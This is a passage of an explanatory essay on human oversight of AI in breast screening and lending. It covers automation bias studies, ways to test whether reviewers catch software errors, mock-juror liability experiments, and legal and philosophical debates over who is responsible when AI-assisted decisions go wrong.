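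The formula also leaves out the mistakes that the human adds. Suppose the software correctly flags another 80 cancers, and the radiologist wrongly dismisses 5% of them, which adds 4 misses. If she catches 12 of the 20 cancers the software missed, the number of women with cancer who get an all-clear still falls from 20 to 12, but if she catches only 4, it stays at 20.

### Mammograms with deliberately wrong advice

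The gap between 0.6 and 0.2 is invented, but experiments have produced gaps of a similar size. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each mammogram. The suggestions for the first 10 were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

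| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the software's suggestion was wrong. Five radiology societies cite this result in a 2024 statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, as one reason to doubt that people and software will reliably catch each other's errors. They also describe the opposite failure, in which people reject good advice because it came from an algorithm.

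The percentages compare mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, so they aren't estimates of c and don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. A rating that is one category off may not change what happens to the woman. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. It's hard to know which way this skews the result, because radiologists might trust better software more and overlook its rare errors even more often, or they might look harder when the patient is real.

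### Better on average, worse when the software is wrong

In a 2025 study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before seeing AI feedback and again afterwards. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

If these effects held for software that is right 90% of the time, average accuracy would rise by about 11.6 points, but participants would get worse at the 10% of cases where they are supposed to catch the software's errors. A hospital that measures only average accuracy could therefore conclude that oversight is working when it has weakened.

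The fall of 4.8 points is much smaller than the drops in the 2023 mammogram experiment, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and measures differ. The fall may have been smaller because the participants had already committed to an answer.

Another study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), asked trainee radiologists why they revised their assessments after seeing the AI output. When they changed a mammogram's category, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A confident report may therefore reflect a reassuring score rather than another look at the image, and later readers could not tell which.

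Researchers can also overcount automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainees, counts an answer as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Some trainees would presumably have made the same mistake without any suggestion, so researchers need to compare that count with unaided answers.

### Where people do correct the software

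People have improved on the software's results in large screening studies. The London arbitrators removed most of the software's false alarms, and radiologists in Copenhagen found cancers despite low scores from the software.

Both groups had help that a lone overseer may lack. The Copenhagen radiologists could compare each image with earlier ones. The arbitrators worked in pairs, and a box on the image showed them where to look. Deciding that a marked spot is harmless is much easier than finding a cancer on an unmarked image. People's success at removing false alarms is therefore weak evidence that they would catch cancers the software misses.

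### Lending decisions with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in lending and hiring in an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The participants made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or an AI programmed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with some of the participants.

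The participants were as likely to follow one system as the other. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

The participants did not always follow the software's recommendations. In an earlier account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that they "largely ignored AI advice". Both accounts can be true. Suppose reviewers reject 30% of the discriminatory recommendations and 30% of the fair ones (an invented figure). Their bank could show a regulator a healthy override rate, although the overrides have no connection with the software's mistakes.

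When participants rejected the advice, they could substitute their own biases. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias than the others, though some remained, so fairer software helped women more than human oversight did in this experiment. In the interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, according to the European Commission.

The participants were professionals, but they weren't lending real money, and their task was hard because discrimination rarely shows in a single file. The result may therefore understate how well an underwriter would catch a simpler error, such as a misread payslip.

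In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) assess what influences the human role in consumer lending decisions. Their institute, HIIG, argues that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. This is plausible, since an underwriter can phone an applicant and learn that her income fell because she was on parental leave. The argument supports sending doubtful files to underwriters, but it doesn't show that they would catch mistakes in files that look clear.

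A lender can test whether its underwriters judge well when they override its credit model. Suppose they approve 200 applicants with scores below the cut-off, and only 16 default when the model predicted 30. The underwriters may have chosen well, or the model may overestimate the risk for everyone in that range. To find out, the lender could also lend to 200 randomly chosen applicants with similar scores. If about 30 of these default, the underwriters picked safer borrowers than the scores alone would have. If only about 16 do, the cut-off is too strict.

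The lender can't run the same check on people whom an underwriter refused despite a high score. They never received a loan, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid it.

### Whether the reviewer can act on what she notices

An underwriter may notice a mistake and still be unable to correct it, because the lender caps approvals below the cut-off. Suppose software refuses 30,000 people, 1,500 of them wrongly, and the lender allows overrides for 1% of refusals. The underwriters can then correct at most 300 of the 1,500 mistakes, so c can't exceed 0.2, however good they are.

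An underwriter may also have little reason to overrule the software. If she approves an applicant it refused and the borrower defaults, the loss will be attributed to her, but if she upholds a wrongful refusal, the lender will probably never find out. By contrast, a cancer that a mammogram reader misses may be diagnosed before the next screening, as an interval cancer, and the screening service will then review the old images.

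### Reading before seeing the AI result

Hospitals and lenders could try several ways to help the responsible human catch more of the machine's errors, but the evidence for most of them is thin. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) acknowledges that direct evidence from breast imaging is limited for several biases.

The simplest remedy is to hide the AI result until the reader has recorded her own opinion, as the Stockholm trial did. In the illustrative example, this cuts the remaining misses from 16 to 8. It also leaves a record of her initial opinion, which may matter to a jury as well as to the hospital.

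A reader who can revise her opinion after seeing the software's marks can benefit from them, but she may also drop a correct suspicion because the software rated the image as normal. A screening service could guard against this by sending every initial disagreement between the reader and the software to arbitration, even if the reader later changes her mind.

AI triage makes it harder to hide the software's score from radiologists. A radiologist who knows she is the only reader of a mammogram also knows that the software gave it a low score. To avoid this, the service could mix low-scoring and high-scoring mammograms in one list and not tell her which ones a colleague will also read.

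To catch the software's errors in lending, an underwriter would have to judge the applicant's payslips and bank statements before seeing the score. This takes as long as deciding without software, so a lender would probably do it only for doubtful applications or a random sample.

### Showing the uncertainty of a result

Software could also indicate when its result is unreliable. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and her colleagues presented a test of this idea at a radiology conference that ended on 3 December 2026. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, explains that their system sorts results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases. For uncertain cases, it advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment. Sensitivity was 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without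 AI. (The summary of Hall's article gives 93% for the new system.)

The improvement is very large, but it may not carry over to ordinary screening. About a third of the cases that unaided readers called normal were cancers, so the test set must have contained far more cancer than a screening programme does. The researchers also found no significant difference in specificity or in overall accuracy across all thresholds. Bahl said larger studies were needed.

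Software that shows its uncertainty might also make some errors harder to catch. It can label a wrong result as reliable, and a radiologist who has learned to trust negatives labeled reliable will probably look at them less carefully. Showing uncertainty seems useful mainly if these labels are seldom wrong, and a hospital would have to check that on its own patients.

### Test cases and shorter lists

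A hospital can learn almost nothing about a reader's c from ordinary work, because someone who read 5,000 low-risk mammograms a year would find only one or two cancers at the rate seen in Copenhagen.

The hospital could instead add 20 old mammograms with known cancers to her list, each with an incorrect AI result of "normal". She would catch about 12 with a c of 0.6 and about 4 with a c of 0.2, so even this small test would usually be enough to distinguish the two values. Airport security similarly projects pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A lender could insert an invented application in which the payslip shows an income of €3,200 and the screen shows €2,300.

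The hospital would have to make sure no real woman received a letter because of a test case. The test could also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously shift their threshold when a list contains more cancer than usual. Twenty extra cancers among 5,000 low-risk mammograms would be about 15 times the number the radiologist normally finds there.

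A regulator would learn more from test cases than from paperwork. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take more resources. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the screen has an override button, but she needs cases with known correct answers to learn whether underwriters press it when the software is wrong.

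Limiting the number of cases per reviewer should also raise c, since a person with 20 minutes for a file can check things that a person with two minutes can't. But a limit can leave more mistakes uncaught if the lender doesn't hire more reviewers. In 200 hours, a reviewer can check 600 refusals at 20 minutes each or 6,000 at two minutes each. If 5% of refusals are wrong, the slow review includes 30 mistakes and the fast one includes 300. If she catches 60% of the mistakes in the slow review, she finds 18, and she would need to catch only 6% in the fast review to find as many.

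A screening programme that requires a human reader can't leave mammograms unread. If it shortens each radiologist's list, it needs more radiologists, who are already scarce.

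## Who is blamed and who pays when the decision was wrong

Even careful radiologists miss some cancers, and even good underwriters refuse some people who would have repaid. The patient may be able to sue for damages, but the refused applicant often can't, because lenders generally have no duty to lend and so many mistaken refusals are legal. In both fields, if anyone pays, it is usually an institution. But the radiologist may also lose her reputation or even her licence, while few people outside the bank learn who the underwriter was.

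### What a patient has to prove

A patient who sues over a missed cancer normally claims negligence. She has to prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, that the clinician's work fell below the legal standard, and that this harmed her. The duty is rarely in dispute, because anyone who reads a patient's scan owes her reasonable care.

Under *Bolam* (1957), English courts do not consider a doctor negligent if a responsible body of doctors in the same field would have done the same. Since *Bolitho* (1997), a judge can reject that body's opinion if it has no logical basis. American courts generally ask what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done. In both countries, each side calls expert witnesses, who usually look at the old scan already knowing what happened to the patient.

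The *Bolam* test is better suited to judging a choice between two treatments than to judging whether a tumour is visible. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority*, three women sued over cervical smears that screeners had passed as normal. The judge first decided what was on the slides, then whether a careful screener could have been confident that they were normal. The women won, and the Court of Appeal upheld the result in 1999. A court could approach a mammogram the same way.

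Courts have barely begun to decide how AI changes this. A radiologist might be negligent for following the software when it is wrong or for overriding it when it is right. Under *Bolam*, much depends on what other radiologists do. If most of them look again whenever the software marks a spot, a radiologist who doesn't will struggle to find experts to defend her. The standard of care can therefore rise as more radiologists use the software, even if the law stays the same.

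Even a patient who proves a careless mistake may get nothing. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a GP wrongly reassured a man about a lump, and the resulting delay of about nine months cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably have died within ten years even with prompt treatment, and English law does not compensate for a lost chance of cure. If his chance had fallen from 60% to 40%, he could have won. Some American states do compensate patients for a lost chance.

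### The hospital's bill and the manufacturer's

An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong, so an English patient normally sues the NHS trust. A national scheme funded by the trusts pays the damages. The radiologist pays nothing, though her professional regulator may investigate her. In private practice she needs her own insurance or indemnity. American patients often sue the radiologist by name. Her insurer normally pays, but it must report the payment to a national database that hospitals check before letting a doctor work there.

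The manufacturer is harder to hold liable. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes the maker of a defective product strictly liable for the injuries it causes, but the Act mainly concerns physical goods. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) concludes that it does not apply to software. Phillips considers the law less settled in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (2026). She cites the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, which thinks the Act would cover AI built into a product such as a smart fridge but not AI sold on its own.

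A patient can still sue the developer for negligence, but then she has to show what it did wrong. She might have to prove, from records that only the company holds, that it tested the software on too few women with dense breasts. Suing the trust is much simpler, because the scan and the report are in her own file.

This also affects how much the trust can recover. Suppose a court awards £300,000 for a cancer that both the radiologist and the software missed, and considers the manufacturer 40% responsible. The trust pays the patient in full and can claim £120,000 back, but only if the manufacturer was legally liable to her. If it was not, the trust bears the whole £300,000 unless the software contract provides otherwise.

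Contracts often favour the developer. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. By contrast, the maker of the retinal test IDx-DR accepts liability for its product's performance, but no specialist works alongside that software, so a contract could not leave the decision to one.

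### Mock jurors and a scan the AI got right

Few American courts have ruled on cases in which a radiologist disagreed with AI, so researchers have put the question to mock jurors. Michael Bernstein of Brown University's medical school led one such experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Participants read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed something on a CT scan. The patient had a brain bleed and suffered irreversible brain damage in one scenario, and died of lung cancer in the other. Within each scenario, the researchers varied the AI's role but kept the radiologist's mistake the same.

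| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 63.5% or 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 65.2% or 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often it misses | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The comparison figures come from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025). The summary gives the two middle lung-cancer figures in inconsistent order, but they are so close that swapping them would barely change the comparison. The difference between AI that flagged the problem and AI that missed it is unlikely to be due to chance in either scenario (p = 0.001 for the bleed and 0.04 for the cancer).

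The AI hurt the radiologist more than it helped. In the brain-bleed case, a correct AI flag raised the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points compared with no AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, that share fell by only about six points, which could easily be due to chance. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that the size of the effect surprised the team.

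Participants may have been reasoning sensibly. A flag is a warning, and someone who dismisses a warning needs a better explanation than someone who never received one. But the strength of that warning depends on how often the software raises false alarms. When Kelly and colleagues ran their software silently at an NHS service, it flagged 11.3% of women. If 1% of women had a cancer that the software flagged, about 91% of its flags would be false alarms. A juror who knows only that the AI flagged the cancer is missing important information about how often its flags are wrong.

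Disclosing the AI's error rates did help the radiologist. The third row of the table shows the effect of disclosing the false omission rate, which is the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. Participants may have concluded that a scan must have been hard to read if a generally reliable program got it wrong, or the figure may have reminded them that machines miss things too. The difference matters to a defence lawyer, because a low error rate would help the radiologist more under the first explanation, and a high one would help more under the second.

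In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports Bernstein's worry that radiologists will protect themselves by ordering extra scans and examinations. If the arbitrators in the London arbitration study had accepted every flag for fear of being sued, they would have recalled 2,307 more women without cancer, about one in 20 of the women in the study.

### Reading the scan twice

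*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026) reports the team's next experiment, which tested whether the order of work matters. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms and had a brain CT scan. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. The radiologist found no bleeding, so the patient received a blood-thinning drug, which is dangerous if the brain is bleeding.

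In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI, then again after the AI had flagged it. According to Penn State, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, and 53% thought so of the one who read it twice. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true gap is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

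The second reading didn't help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. But participants were judging how the radiologist worked, which is what negligence is about. Most apparently didn't think that looking twice at a bleed with a warning on the screen left the radiologist with even less excuse, though one could argue that it did. A majority, 53%, still blamed the radiologist. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) notes that the study did not explore the participants' reasons.

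Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that two readings take longer but lower the risk of liability when the radiologist misses something. The extra work may be modest if the radiologist reads every scan first without the AI and looks again only at those the AI flags. At a flag rate of 11.3%, that is at most 113 second looks for every 1,000 scans. Reading first without the AI also protects patients by guarding against automation bias.

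### What a mock jury can't decide

None of these percentages is the chance of losing a lawsuit. The participants read a short summary, without expert witnesses or cross-examination, and the figures count individual answers, whereas real jurors discuss a case and may change one another's minds. The participants also answered only part of the legal question, because a jury that finds a breach of duty must still decide whether it caused the harm and how much to award in damages.

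Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, though lawyers negotiating a settlement may consider how they think jurors would decide. In England, a judge decides clinical negligence cases without a jury and gives written reasons. A judge could also give a flag too much weight in hindsight, but the experiments don't show how often judges would do so.

The comparisons between versions are more reliable than the percentages. Each participant read a randomly assigned version, so differences in their politics or experience of doctors should mostly cancel out. We can be fairly confident that a flag makes people judge the radiologist more harshly in these scenarios. We know much less about how people would judge cases where a woman's mammogram carried a low-risk score or a hospital had set the software's threshold badly.

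### What a lender pays for a refusal

Liability in lending mostly depends on whether the refusal broke a rule. A lender may have to pay if it discriminated, used the applicant's data unlawfully or failed to give her the reasons for the refusal.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant who sues alone can claim her actual loss and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In the EU, the GDPR entitles her to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, including distress, but she has to prove the damage. Regulators can impose much larger fines, but the applicant does not receive them.

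A borrower who is unlawfully refused credit often loses too little to justify a lawsuit. Suppose a bank refuses her a three-year loan of €10,000 at 7% interest, and she borrows the money elsewhere at 12%. The second loan costs her about €840 more, and a lawyer could easily charge more than that to review her case.

In the example of the stranger's telephone bill, the lender may have done nothing unlawful, since it relied on a score that looked genuine. American law lets the applicant sue a credit agency that failed to take reasonable care over the accuracy of her record. It is harder for her to sue the telephone company, which made the original mistake. She can generally sue it over the false report only if she has disputed the report through the agency and the company hasn't investigated properly.

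### The Earnest settlement

A public authority can pursue a case that isn't worth an individual's trouble. In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that its automated underwriting disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, and that the company had not tested its models for such effects.

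One of the factors was the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and payment history could therefore get different results because of how often other people from their colleges had defaulted. If colleges with many Black and Hispanic students have higher default rates, the factor will tend to count against those groups, even though the model contains no information about race. The attorney general also objected to a rule that automatically refused applicants with certain immigration statuses, and to notices that did not give applicants accurate reasons.

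Earnest agreed to pay the state, test its models and adopt written controls on their use. Because it settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement was with the company, not with whoever chose the default rate as a factor. That is reasonable if the aim is to change the model, since only the company could do that, but strange if the aim is to find a culprit.

An underwriter would probably not have noticed the problem in a single file. The case rested partly on state law, so the federal regulator's removal of the effects test in 2026 does not by itself stop a state from bringing a similar case.

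### When the loan officer is exposed

A loan officer who follows the bank's rules and makes an honest mistake faces little legal risk from the applicant, because the law treats the bank as the lender. The bank may still discipline or dismiss her, and she might lose a bonus if too many of her borrowers default.

A loan officer can be held personally responsible for her own misconduct. In Britain, an employee who refuses someone credit because of race can be liable under the Equality Act, alongside the bank. American rules define "creditor" broadly enough that an applicant could try to sue an individual who regularly takes part in credit decisions, though the bank is the more obvious target. An officer who takes a bribe or falsifies an applicant's income can face prosecution. British regulators can also fine ordinary staff at financial firms for breaking basic conduct rules, such as the duty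 to act with integrity. Senior managers have heavier duties.

None of this covers a loan officer who confirms software's mistaken refusal of credit. If she confirms a thousand refusals without reading a file, her bank may be in breach of data protection law, but she probably isn't. A radiologist who signed a thousand reports without looking at the scans would be risking her career.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

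The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what learning machines do. We hold the manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine responsible because that person knows how it works, can predict what it will do and can influence it. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour through experience, so neither its makers nor its users can predict what it will do next. If responsibility requires control, nobody has enough control to be responsible. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines or accept what he called a responsibility gap.

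The premise about learning doesn't fit much of the software in these two fields. A developer usually trains a mammogram reader or a credit score and then locks it, so that it treats the same input the same way until the next update. Matthias could reply that locking it doesn't help much, because a program with millions of parameters can still surprise its makers on an image they have never seen. That seems right, since nobody at the manufacturer could have told in advance which 14 low-scoring women in Copenhagen had cancer.

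People can control a risk without predicting each result. A hospital that tests software on 50,000 old mammograms can estimate roughly how many cancers the software will miss, though not which ones. If the hospital then lets the software work alone, it has chosen to accept that number of misses and can be held responsible for that choice. We reason the same way about dog owners, who can't predict every bite but can choose whether to use a lead.

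The law requires even less control than that to hold someone liable. A hospital pays for a radiologist's negligence even though it did not control how she read the image, and a manufacturer under strict liability pays, within limits, for a defect it could not reasonably have prevented. A legislature can therefore close the gap in compensation whenever it chooses. A gap in answerability would remain, because the hospital and the manufacturer may both be unable to explain why the software rated this woman's image as normal.

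There is hardly any responsibility gap if a radiologist has read the mammogram herself, because she could have called the woman back for more tests and can explain what she saw, even if software influenced her. Matthias's problem arises when software clears a mammogram that no radiologist opens, as in the strategy the Spanish trial tested.

His argument works less well for loans, although lending is where people most often feel that nobody is responsible. Many credit scores are simple sums of points that their makers understand thoroughly. Even when no loan officer is involved, people chose the factors and the cut-off. In the case of the stranger's bill, the applicant struggled because she faced three companies, and replacing the scoring model with a points table on paper would not have helped her.

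### Elish's moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person nearest to an accident can take the blame for it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls that person's position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Many people blamed the operators, who had been working with misleading information. She argues that automation takes control away from people faster than our habits of blame adjust, so we keep blaming the pilot or the operator.

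Some survey evidence fits her account. Johns Hopkins University researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls how the technology is used.

We still have to show that the nearest human was blamed "unduly", because sometimes that person was careless. Whether the blame is fair depends on what she could have done with the time, information and authority she had.

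Medical Protection, which defends doctors and helps pay claims against them, describes a hypothetical case. AI screens a man's chest X-ray and finds nothing. A consultant radiologist, reassured by this, also reports no significant abnormality. Six months later the man has incurable lung cancer, and a review of the first X-ray finds an abnormality that should have led to further tests. Medical Protection calls a clinician who absorbs all the liability a "liability sink" and argues that the manufacturer should share it.

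Sharing responsibility seems fair, but the radiologist is not just a crumple zone here, because the abnormality was visible and it was the radiologist's job to look for it. Being reassured by software explains the mistake but does not excuse it, unless the hospital had made the mistake very hard to avoid. If the hospital had allowed only 20 seconds for each X-ray that the AI had cleared, Elish's description of a crumple zone would fit much better, and the manager who set that pace would deserve more of the blame than the radiologist's name on the report suggests.

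The mock-juror experiments give Elish's argument mixed support. Participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI was right, as one would expect if people excuse the machine and look for a human to blame. But a radiologist who has seen a correct flag also has more information, and so more control, which could also explain the extra blame. An AI that made the same mistake took hardly any blame off the radiologist, which fits Elish's argument better.

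A loan officer fits Elish's idea of a crumple zone even less well, because the applicant doesn't know the officer's name and the bank pays any damages. The bank may still blame the officer if she approves a loan despite a low score and the borrower defaults. But people outside the bank tend to blame "the computer". This can protect whoever set the cut-off, which is the reverse of what Elish describes, where blaming a human protects the machine.

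Her account therefore seems most useful when a radiologist reads alone under time pressure, and Matthias's when nobody reads the mammogram. A hospital that moved from the first arrangement to the second would spare its radiologists some undeserved blame, but its patients would have fewer people who could explain what happened.

### The European directive on defective products

The EU is making manufacturers easier to sue. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the product liability directive of 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI sold as a standalone product. Manufacturers can't contract out of their liability to injured people. If technical complexity makes it very difficult for a claimant to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court may presume either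 one if the claimant shows it is at least likely.

The injured person must still prove that the product was defective, which broadly means less safe than people are entitled to expect. A missed cancer doesn't prove this by itself, because all screening software misses some cancers, as all radiologists do. A program that performs as well as its maker promised may not be defective. A patient would have a stronger case if an update had doubled the number of misses, or if the software failed on images from a type of X-ray machine that the maker had listed as suitable.

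If the product was defective, a radiologist's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. In Medical Protection's X-ray case, the family could claim the full sum from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover a share from the hospital. The radiologist would no longer be the only defendant who is easy to sue. But most older software stays under the old rules, so for some years two patients at the same hospital could have different rights depending on when the software used in their care reached the market.

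Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland because of post-Brexit arrangements there, but not in Great Britain. A patient in Belfast could then have a claim against a software company even if a patient in Birmingham would not.

### What the doctors' organisations want

In a June 2026 report, Medical Protection asks the British government to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, drawing on the European directive. It argues that developers would make safer tools if they paid for defects, and that doctors would be more willing to use them. It also notes that taxpayers now pay for claims against the NHS.

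The organisation has an interest in the answer, since it would pay less if manufacturers paid more. Its warning that doctors could be "wholly liable" also applies more to private practice than to an NHS hospital, where the trust would pay. But its central complaint is sound. A trust that buys a defective scanner can seek compensation from the manufacturer under the 1987 Act, and it is hard to see why a patient's rights should depend on whether the defect was in the hardware or the software.

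Phillips notes, as an argument for keeping negligence, that a court can fit it to the facts and ask who owed a duty to whom. Strict liability need not replace negligence, because a patient could claim under either. The government has made no commitment. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing product liability, and Freshfields' *UK product liability reform* (2025) expects the review to cover AI. Pulse (2026) reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles claims against the NHS, is drafting guidance on liability for AI.

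Delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 that calls for more protection for doctors. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the association will seek laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation. Bettelheim adds that the AMA also wants protection for physicians who use a tool as intended, and compulsory liability insurance for AI companies. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that institution to be held responsible for harmful errors.

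The last proposal is the most persuasive, because an institution that removes a doctor's choice has taken over part of the decision. The protection for doctors who reject AI output needs more careful drafting. Suppose a sound program correctly flags a brain bleed, and a radiologist dismisses the flag without looking at the scan again. The product is not defective, so the manufacturer owes nothing. If the law also shields the radiologist, and the hospital's liability depends on hers, the patient has nobody to sue. A narrower rule would avoid this by saying that disagreeing with AI is not negligence in itself, while still requiring the doctor to have taken reasonable care.

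The AMA's October 2026 guidance offers a better principle. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* explains that it assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. For a missed cancer, the manufacturer might be responsible for a weakness it knew about, the hospital for the threshold and the workload, and the radiologist for what was visible on the image. The guidance is not binding and concerns AI agents that perform clinical tasks, but the principle applies equally well to AI that reads mammograms.

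An American policy group, the Cicero Institute, would go much further and license the company as a health care provider. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the institute's model bill for state legislatures. A licensed company's AI could diagnose and treat patients without a human supervising each case, and a patient who relied on it would have a provider–patient relationship with the service. To move beyond a provisional two-year licence, the service would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

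The bill would at least make it clear whom the patient could sue. But if the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically get its provisional licence based on its own sworn statement, so patients could be relying on the service before anyone outside the company had checked it.

A refused loan applicant gains nothing from these proposals. The European directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. If defective scoring software costs her €840 in extra interest, she has to show that the lender or the credit agency broke some other law to recover it.
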